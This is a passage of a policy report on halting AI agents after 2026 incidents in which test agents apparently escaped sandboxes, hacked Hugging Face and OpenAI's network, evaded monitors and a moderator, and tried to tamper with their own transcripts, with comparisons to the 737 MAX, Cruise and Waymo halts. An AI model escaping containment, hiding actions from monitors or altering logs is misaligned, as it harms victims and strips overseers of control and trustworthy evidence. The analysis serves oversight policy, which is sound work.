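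OpenAI reported that its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. This is a much lower standard than having no way out at all. It may be realistic, because testing cannot prove that a capable agent will never find a way out. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and decided that it had passed.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside the company could object in time. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had published weaknesses found in an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. In June, by contrast, government researchers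 tested Fable 5's new safeguards as well as the old ones.

Anthropic has also paused training. Fortune (2026) reported one pause on 2 September and connected it, like OpenAI's, to the summer's agent hacks. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend), and said no incident had prompted the decision.

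Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Neither step applied to models that customers were already using.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's ‘We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2’* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Research that continued during the delay probably explains part of the difference. The estimate is a good reason not to expect one company's pause to delay those capabilities much. Amodei's stated purpose, however, was to make the training safer, which the estimate does not measure.

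These pauses mainly stopped development. OpenAI's September pause came closest to halting agents, since it covered tool use. But the company later described the resumed work as training and "internal inference", which suggests that customers' agents kept running throughout.

### The ground stop and the 737 MAX

Regulators have much more experience of stopping and restarting aircraft and driverless cars. The table compares four cases.

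| Halt | Length | Legal basis | Test for return | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ground stop, 13 November 2026 | Over four hours | Federal control of airspace | Working communications | Thousands of cancelled flights |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 13 March 2019 | 20 months in the US | Emergency order under aviation safety law | Approved software, wiring changes, checks on each aircraft and pilot training | About $20 billion for Boeing, before lost orders |
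| Cruise in California, 24 October 2023 | Driverless service never resumed | State permit rules | Steps set by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles | Contributed to the closure of the robotaxi business |
| Waymo on California freeways, 11 November 2026 | No end known by early December | State powers over driverless cars | None known to be public | Loss of freeway rides |

The ground stop began after overloaded switches and routers started giving inconsistent data at the centres that direct planes between airports, and controllers shut down the affected systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control and certifies aircraft, halted departures 18 minutes after the trouble started, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026).

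More than 3,000 flights bound for US airports were in the air at the time, as The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026) reported. The FAA let planes already flying continue to their destinations. By 8 p.m. Eastern time, shortly before the order ended, airlines had cancelled 5,000 flights and more than 10,000 had been delayed, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Cancellations continued the next morning because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

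The FAA could act within minutes because it ran the faulty network itself and could account for every flight. The restart condition was also fairly simple, since communications either worked reliably or did not. After the previous national ground stop, in January 2023, departures resumed in less than two hours. The FAA determined only later that contractors had accidentally deleted important files.

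Engineers can safely end a halt on a router before they understand the cause, as long as they can see that the fault has gone, because a router does not search for new ways to fail. OpenAI followed much the same reasoning on 7 July, and its agents found another way out within hours.

An agent may be halfway through moving a company's files or paying its invoices when officials order a halt, and stopping inference at once could leave the files or accounts in disorder. Officials could let agents finish what they had started, as the FAA let planes already in the air land. But that would also give a hostile agent time to finish, so the exception would make sense only for agents that nobody suspects.

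The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better model for a long investigation. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage pointed to similarities between the crashes. Many other countries had already done so. About 387 of the aircraft were in service worldwide, and aviation authorities had a registration number and an operator for each.

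Investigators traced both crashes to flight control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors and to limit how often and how strongly it could act. In August 2020, the FAA published the changes it intended to require and invited public comment.

The FAA lifted its grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, but only for aircraft that met the final requirements. Airlines had to install new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and fly each plane without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. FAA staff spent about 60,000 hours on the review, and Steve Dickson, the agency's head and a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft himself.

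Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022, two years after the planes began flying passengers again. The FAA needed to know what had failed and to have a repair it could test and, if necessary, reject, but it did not wait for a complete account. An AI regulator could likewise allow a restart while investigators were still looking for other incidents.

The same case shows that a regulator's technical staff are not enough if the company controls what they learn. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about MCAS. OpenAI's September restart depended even more on what the company said, since no regulator had to approve it.

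### Cruise and Waymo

Companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars in the state. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect, because it said the cars were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise insisted it had shown them everything. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that they had not told officials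 about the dragging.

The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to get its permits back. Cruise could keep testing in the state with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, it stopped driverless operations across the country, and it then recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. Cruise had resumed only supervised driving in a few cities when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension was only part of the reason.

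Losing the regulator's trust hurt Cruise badly. If it had described the dragging clearly at the first meeting, the DMV might still have suspended it, but the two sides could have concentrated on the software. A halt order for AI agents could require full access to transcripts and logs before a restart, so that withholding evidence would only prolong the halt. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unusually good access, but it did so voluntarily and could withdraw it.

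California's order against Waymo three years later was much narrower. On 11 November 2026, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several of the cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, its cars were still providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

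The state could limit the order to freeways because the cars had gone wrong there, and because Waymo always knows what kind of road each car is on. Stopping the cars on all roads might also have made travel more dangerous. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

A comparable order for agents might cover only logins and payments. It would be harder to enforce, because an agent in a bank account is often harder to spot than a driverless car on a freeway. It would work best if the developer could disable those actions itself.

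### What a restart test for agents would need

Officials knew which vehicles an order covered in the 737 MAX, Cruise and Waymo cases, but in July OpenAI at first missed a version of its own research model. A developer can copy a model in minutes, and an open-weight model may have thousands of copies that nobody has counted. A restart test for a closed model would have to begin with an inventory of its versions and the credentials its agents had obtained, and someone other than the developer would have to check that inventory.

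Some government staff at CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain could already do the checking, but neither body can order a halt or decide when one ends. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers but less reliable access to models. The FAA was able to combine expertise, access and the authority to refuse, but no AI regulator has yet shown that it can do the same.

A clear test for restarting is the easiest of these to create because it doesn't require a new agency. OpenAI's September condition is a reasonable starting point. A government could require the same two steps, closing the known gap and attacking the repaired system, but publish the standard beforehand and have outsiders run the attack. Work could then resume in stages, as OpenAI's research jobs did in August, with the riskiest work last.

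OpenAI took 11 days to find and fix new weaknesses in September, while METR and Redwood published their findings about July four weeks after agreeing terms. A halt on one developer's risky tests could therefore plausibly last a few weeks if investigators had full access from the first day, but it would last longer if they had to negotiate for each set of transcripts.

Approval to restart would also stay valid for less time than in aviation. Airlines could fly the repaired 737 MAX for years with much the same design. AI developers release new models every few months and change their test environments even more often, and a more capable model may find a way out of the environment that its predecessor missed. An approval would have to specify the model and environment tested, and the developer would need a new approval after a major change to either.

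## The case for and against halting agents during an investigation

Investigators rarely understand an AI incident in its first days, so officials would usually have to decide whether to order a halt before they knew what had gone wrong. Waiting might let the agents do more damage, but an immediate halt might shut down tools that victims were using to defend themselves, or stop the wrong company's agents. The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about both risks.

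### Harm whose extent nobody knows

Early accounts of a breach tend to undercount the victims. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Modal's chief technology officer confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Researchers discovered the takeover of the German wiki in early September. SecurityWeek reported that it had apparently begun in May, and that the agents had changed the style of their posts to get past a moderator who was trying to delete the posts. Within days, researchers had found traces of agents on 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026).

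The break-in to OpenAI's own network is the best example of harm that a prompt halt could have prevented. Agents broke in on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended, and were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

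The agents' use of other websites is weaker evidence for a halt. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that their actions there did not amount to hacking, and these agents, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face, had permission to use the web. A halt in July would also have come too late to prevent whatever they had done since May. Unknown harm can turn out to be minor, so not knowing its extent justifies a short halt better than a long one.

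### Evidence, shared flaws and incentives

Agents that keep running can spoil the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and that more than 15% of the tasks the main coordinating agent assigned were devoted to this tampering. By 13 July the agents could fake new entries but had not found a way to alter old ones, though they might have with more time.

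Companies can also protect records without a halt by copying them to a system the agents cannot reach. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of the testing group Apollo Research, recommended to a Senate subcommittee that companies preserve agents' written reasoning, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A halt adds the most protection when agents already control the machine that holds the evidence, as they did on 5 July, when OpenAI took Artifactory offline and preserved its storage.

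A halt also gives engineers time to repair a flaw that several companies share. Artifactory is a commercial product, and OpenAI reported the first weakness to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July. Two days later, agents were exploiting another, previously unknown weakness. The testing company Irregular was involved in both Anthropic's and Meta's incidents. OpenAI has since reported separate cases in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluators' tests. One was at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access.

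If one evaluator's mistake can expose several developers' tests, it makes sense to suspend all of that evaluator's tests until somebody has checked its set-up. That is not a reason to stop a travel company's booking agent as well. The US aviation regulator showed similar restraint after the ground stop of 13 November. Within two days, before it knew the root cause, it had switched off one broadcasting function on about 60 routers like those that had flooded its network, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

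Supporters also expect the threat of a halt to make developers more careful. OpenAI had plenty of warnings before July. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research job had used Hugging Face credentials they found online to set up a repository there. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June might have decided differently if a breach could have halted the company's testing for weeks.

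But they might not have, because they did not see how serious the situation was, and a penalty does little to help people notice what they have missed. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that a mandatory off switch will create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and then stop competing to be safer. Neither side has much data. The one US halt so far did speed up a repair, but the repair was to a model's filters, and Anthropic could start on it immediately.

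### Defenders need the same tools

Hugging Face relied on AI from the start of its response in July. It first spotted the intrusion through a security system that uses a language model to sort real warnings from the daily noise. Staff then had AI agents work through a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

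Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models through commercial programming interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the large amounts of real attack code they had to submit. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that "defenders need the same capabilities" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Delangue's business depends on open models, but his staff's experience supports his claim.

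A halt on all hosted models would put every victim in Hugging Face's position, and many would lack the hardware to run a substitute. It could also hamper the investigation. An order to stop GPT-5.6 Sol everywhere would have deprived METR and Redwood of the main tool they used to read the agents' transcripts.

This argument has limits. Safeguards, not a government order, blocked Hugging Face's work, and the company wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". An order could also exempt approved defenders, as the Commerce Department eventually did for Mythos 5. That exemption took two weeks in June, which is too slow for an attack that lasts four days. One would help only if officials had drawn up the list of defenders beforehand.

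An order to American AI companies might do little to stop attackers, who would still have their own tools. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source platform that criminals and state-backed hackers use to automate break-ins. Some of these intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* (Sunnucks, 2026).

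### Dependent services and foreign rivals

A broad halt would also break services that now depend on agents. No government has stopped every agent at once, so the evidence is indirect. We can learn little from the June order, because it came so soon after the models' release. Government security work might suffer too. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in November that CISA could do its job despite deep staff cuts "because of new technology that has come in", but he did not say what the technology was.

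A longer halt would do more damage. A company can postpone some of an agent's work for an afternoon and hand some of it back to people. After two weeks it would have a backlog, and it might no longer employ the people who used to do the work. Banks and hospitals already plan for losing power or network connections, and they could plan for losing agents in the same way, which would make any later halt less damaging.

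Opponents also worry that a halt would help China. "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems," Thierer told Reason. Reason compared AI with commercial drones, a market it said China had come to dominate while US companies faced years of approvals and paperwork. At the Senate hearing, Republicans Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the need to keep up with China.

The drone example is more relevant to the Sanders and Casar bill than to an emergency order, because a permanent approval system and a halt of a few days are very different burdens. A short halt on one company's hacking tests would hardly change the race. Customers might still leave if they expected halts to be frequent and unpredictable, which was the senators' complaint about the June order.

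### Concealment and abuse

If reporting an incident could lead to a halt, companies would have a reason not to report incidents, or not to look for them. Anthropic chose to review its past tests after the July breach and published what it found. Its lawyers might have advised against the review if each break-in it uncovered could have led the government to shut down a model.

However, companies already keep some incidents to themselves. OpenAI did not announce the takeover of the German wiki before outsiders found it, even though it faced no legal threat of a halt at the time. According to Fortune (2026), the company argued that the episode resembled others it had disclosed and that the industry lacks a standard for reporting such behaviour. Companies would be less tempted to hide incidents if the law required them to report and penalised hiding an incident more heavily than having one. The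 growing number of outsiders who look for traces of agents would also reduce the temptation. Reuters drew on six independent investigations for its September report.

A government could also misuse the power. Thierer called a mandated switch for any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused." Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies in 2010, but the sponsors abandoned the idea partly because it could threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

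The current administration has given people reason to worry that officials could use halt orders to punish companies. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. A halt order could punish a company faster than a purchasing rule, since it can do damage before a judge reviews it.

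Yet refusing to pass a new law would not remove this danger. As Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises it, Rozenshtein's argument about the June order is that the government can already shut down leading models and has no coherent standard for when it should. A statute could add a trigger, a deadline and a quick hearing, but it would limit abuse only if it also stopped officials from using export controls instead. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen argue that the current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The same article cites a September poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. Officials could therefore face strong pressure to act during a scare, whether or not agents had caused it.

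### The outages of November 2026

The country had such a scare in mid-November, when several large computer systems failed within a week. The dates in the table come from The New Indian Express' *Tech outages*, and the explanations come from that article and the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'*.

| Start | System | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft email and office software | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
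| 13 November | US air traffic communications | A data overload after a router installation |
| 13 November | Workday payroll services | A backup test that went wrong |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An unspecified internal update |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's internal network | Trouble during scheduled maintenance |

Many people suspected that an attack or rogue AI had caused the outages. Some in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared cause such as a vendor, an update or AI. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought it very unlikely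 that a common agent was behind the failures but could not rule it out.

Officials were more confident. Mullin was "98% sure" that no foreign actor was responsible, and he, the director of national intelligence and the FBI's deputy director told a House committee that they had no evidence of malicious attacks. Marcus Rogers, who directs a computer forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies could rule out an attack if they did not yet know the cause. His question was fair for the earliest denials, but engineers can often see that a router has flooded a network before they know why.

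The best evidence against a common cause is a count of outages. According to MeriTalk (2026), Rob Karas of CISA told a conference on 18 November that his team had compared the week with the previous 52 and found that outages "were up a little bit", but not significantly. Large networks fail all the time, and people noticed these failures because they hit airlines, banks and Apple in quick succession. Karas's count does not explain why the failures were so severe, but it gives little reason to suspect a hidden attacker.

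AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Senator Warner argued that AI is finding weaknesses across huge numbers of systems, which pressures companies and agencies to install many patches at once on systems that cannot handle the pace. Representative James Walkinshaw said everyone was "frantically patching systems", and Starks (2026) found that several other lawmakers shared this view in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. This account is plausible in general, but the companies and agencies involved did not say that AI-found flaws had prompted the particular changes that failed, and the air traffic failure followed the replacement of an old copper line that was due to be discontinued.

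Nobody is known to have proposed halting agents that week. A presidential order to do so on Saturday 14 November would have come after flights resumed on Friday evening. It would not have fixed JPMorgan's bug or Apple's update, and companies would still have had to install the backlog of repairs AI had already found.

A halt could have made the country less safe. Google warned that same week that hackers were using AI to examine software updates, identify the flaw each one repaired and build an attack on anyone who had not yet installed it. A company without its agents would have tested and installed updates more slowly while these attackers carried on. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, accepted that faster patching might cause more outages but called the pace "vital".

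It would also have been hard to tell whether the halt worked. JPMorgan, Apple and the National Security Agency would probably all have had problems in its first four days, and some people would have taken that as proof that the agents were evading the order. The calmer days that followed would have looked like success, although a lull is normal after an unusual cluster of problems.

Ending the halt would have been even harder. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the aviation network, did not publish its finding of incompatible routers until 30 November, according to WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). On 2 December the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation of the contractor, as Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reported. If the president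 had promised to keep agents off until investigators explained the outages, the agents would still have been off in December.

### An illustrative cost comparison

A simple calculation shows when acting on suspicion makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the suspected agents are the cause, *H* the harm they would do each day if they are, *s* the share of them that the order would actually stop, and *C* the daily cost of the halt, including any extra damage that attackers do while defenders lack their tools. The expected harm prevented each day is *p* × *s* × *H*, so a halt is worthwhile if

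*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

Every number in the following table is invented for illustration. None is an estimate of what a real halt would cost or prevent.

| Illustrative case | *p* | *H* per day | *s* | Harm prevented per day | *C* per day | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents, during outages like November's | 2% | $1 billion | 60% | $12 million | $500 million | 83% |
| All agents, during an attack on the power grid | 30% | $10 billion | 60% | $1.8 billion | $500 million | 8% |
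| Hacking tests at all leading developers, source unknown | 10% | $20 million | 95% | $1.9 million | $8 million | 42% |
| Hacking tests at one identified developer | 90% | $20 million | 95% | $17.1 million | $2 million | 11% |

In the first case, the halt costs about 40 times as much as the harm it prevents. Better enforcement would not justify it, since stopping every agent would raise the benefit only to $20 million a day. For the halt to break even, officials would need to be 83% sure that agents were the cause, or the harm would have to be about $42 billion a day. The 2% used here does not follow directly from Mullin's 98%, because he was talking about foreign actors, and an agent could go wrong without one.

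In the power grid case, an order to halt agents can prevent more harm than it costs, because the harm is ten times as large and the suspicion much stronger. But this depends on the share of the attackers' agents it stops. If the attackers were running open-weight models and the order stopped only 10% of their agents, it would prevent $300 million of harm a day and cost $500 million. It would have to stop at least 17% of them to break even.

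The last two cases involve the same agents doing the same damage, but in the second, officials know which developer to write to. This raises the chance of being right from 10% to 90% and lowers the cost, because the other developers can carry on testing. The expected result changes from a loss of about $6 million a day to a gain of about $15 million a day. In July, this information became available between the 16th, when Hugging Face announced an attack by unknown agents, and the 20th, when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

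The length of the halt can also reverse the result. If the agents in the last case would have stopped on their own after three days, the halt would prevent about $51 million of harm however long it lasted. Its cost would grow by $2 million a day and exceed that benefit on day 26. Officials therefore have good reason to set an expiry date and renew the order only if new evidence supports it.

The calculation leaves out benefits of a halt that are hard to quantify, such as the evidence it preserves, the care it encourages and the precedent it sets. It also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size, though many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid that chance. Including these factors could change the answer in a close case, but they would have to be very large to justify halting every agent in a week like November's.

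### Narrower orders and permissions

Halting one developer avoids most of the disruption, if officials identify the right one. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because that power covers development, it might apply to an internal test more easily than the AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes structured testing. But the July breach was probably not catastrophic enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

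Companies can also take away an agent's permissions and leave the model running. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says an agent cannot get around the block, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The claim is more plausible for credentials the company manages itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used passwords and tokens they had found on the internet, which no operator at OpenAI could have cancelled.

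For ordinary business agents, cutting permissions is still usually the better first step. It does little harm, so by the calculation above it makes sense even on weak suspicion, and the company can reverse it in minutes if the suspicion proves wrong.

### Liability

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would rather make companies pay for the damage. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents at a hearing on 30 September. He predicted that developers would give more attention to how they train their models if they knew they would be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

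Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to businesses and people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but they did not put reasonable safeguards in place. These terms come from MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

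The bill would address a weakness in current law, under which OpenAI could say that it never intended its agents to break in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing them for that ability, so the argument would be about whether its sandbox was a reasonable safeguard. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that proving intent can be a problem under laws written for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful.

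Liability disrupts only those who have done harm, and it gives companies a reason to be careful even when no regulator is watching. Its main weakness is timing, because a verdict comes long after the attack. The bill partly addresses this by letting the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block an operator or developer that commits or attempts a hacking offence. In effect, a judge could order a halt after seeing some evidence. This protects better against abuse than an order from a cabinet secretary, though the attorney general would still need to know whom to sue.

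The threat of lawsuits could also make companies disclose less. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that earlier signals "could have triggered an earlier response", an admission that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against it. The Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company the same week. A liability law would therefore work better alongside a rule that requires companies to report incidents even when their lawyers advise against it.

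### Mandatory disclosure

Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked the senators for more public information about what leading models can do, how well their safeguards work and when agents misbehave. The White House prefers promises, such as the commitment to certain safety values that AI executives signed on 29 September, which Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

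Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide what to include. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report on the breach left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Investigators would want to see that prompt because its wording might help explain why so many agents kept looking for ways to cheat.

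Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would have to notify Congress of the most serious ones within 48 hours, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

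Reporting cannot stop an agent, and a department that received thousands of trivial reports might overlook an important one. But a seven-day reporting deadline could have changed what happened in July. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. If that counted as a security breach, OpenAI's report would have been due by 12 July, while agents were inside Hugging Face. If the alert of 27 June had counted, the report would have been due by 4 July, a week before the intrusion began.

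When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, officials could have compared it with a report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a server during a hacking test. They would then have had good reason to ask OpenAI whether its agents were responsible, and to order that one test to stop if the answer was yes.
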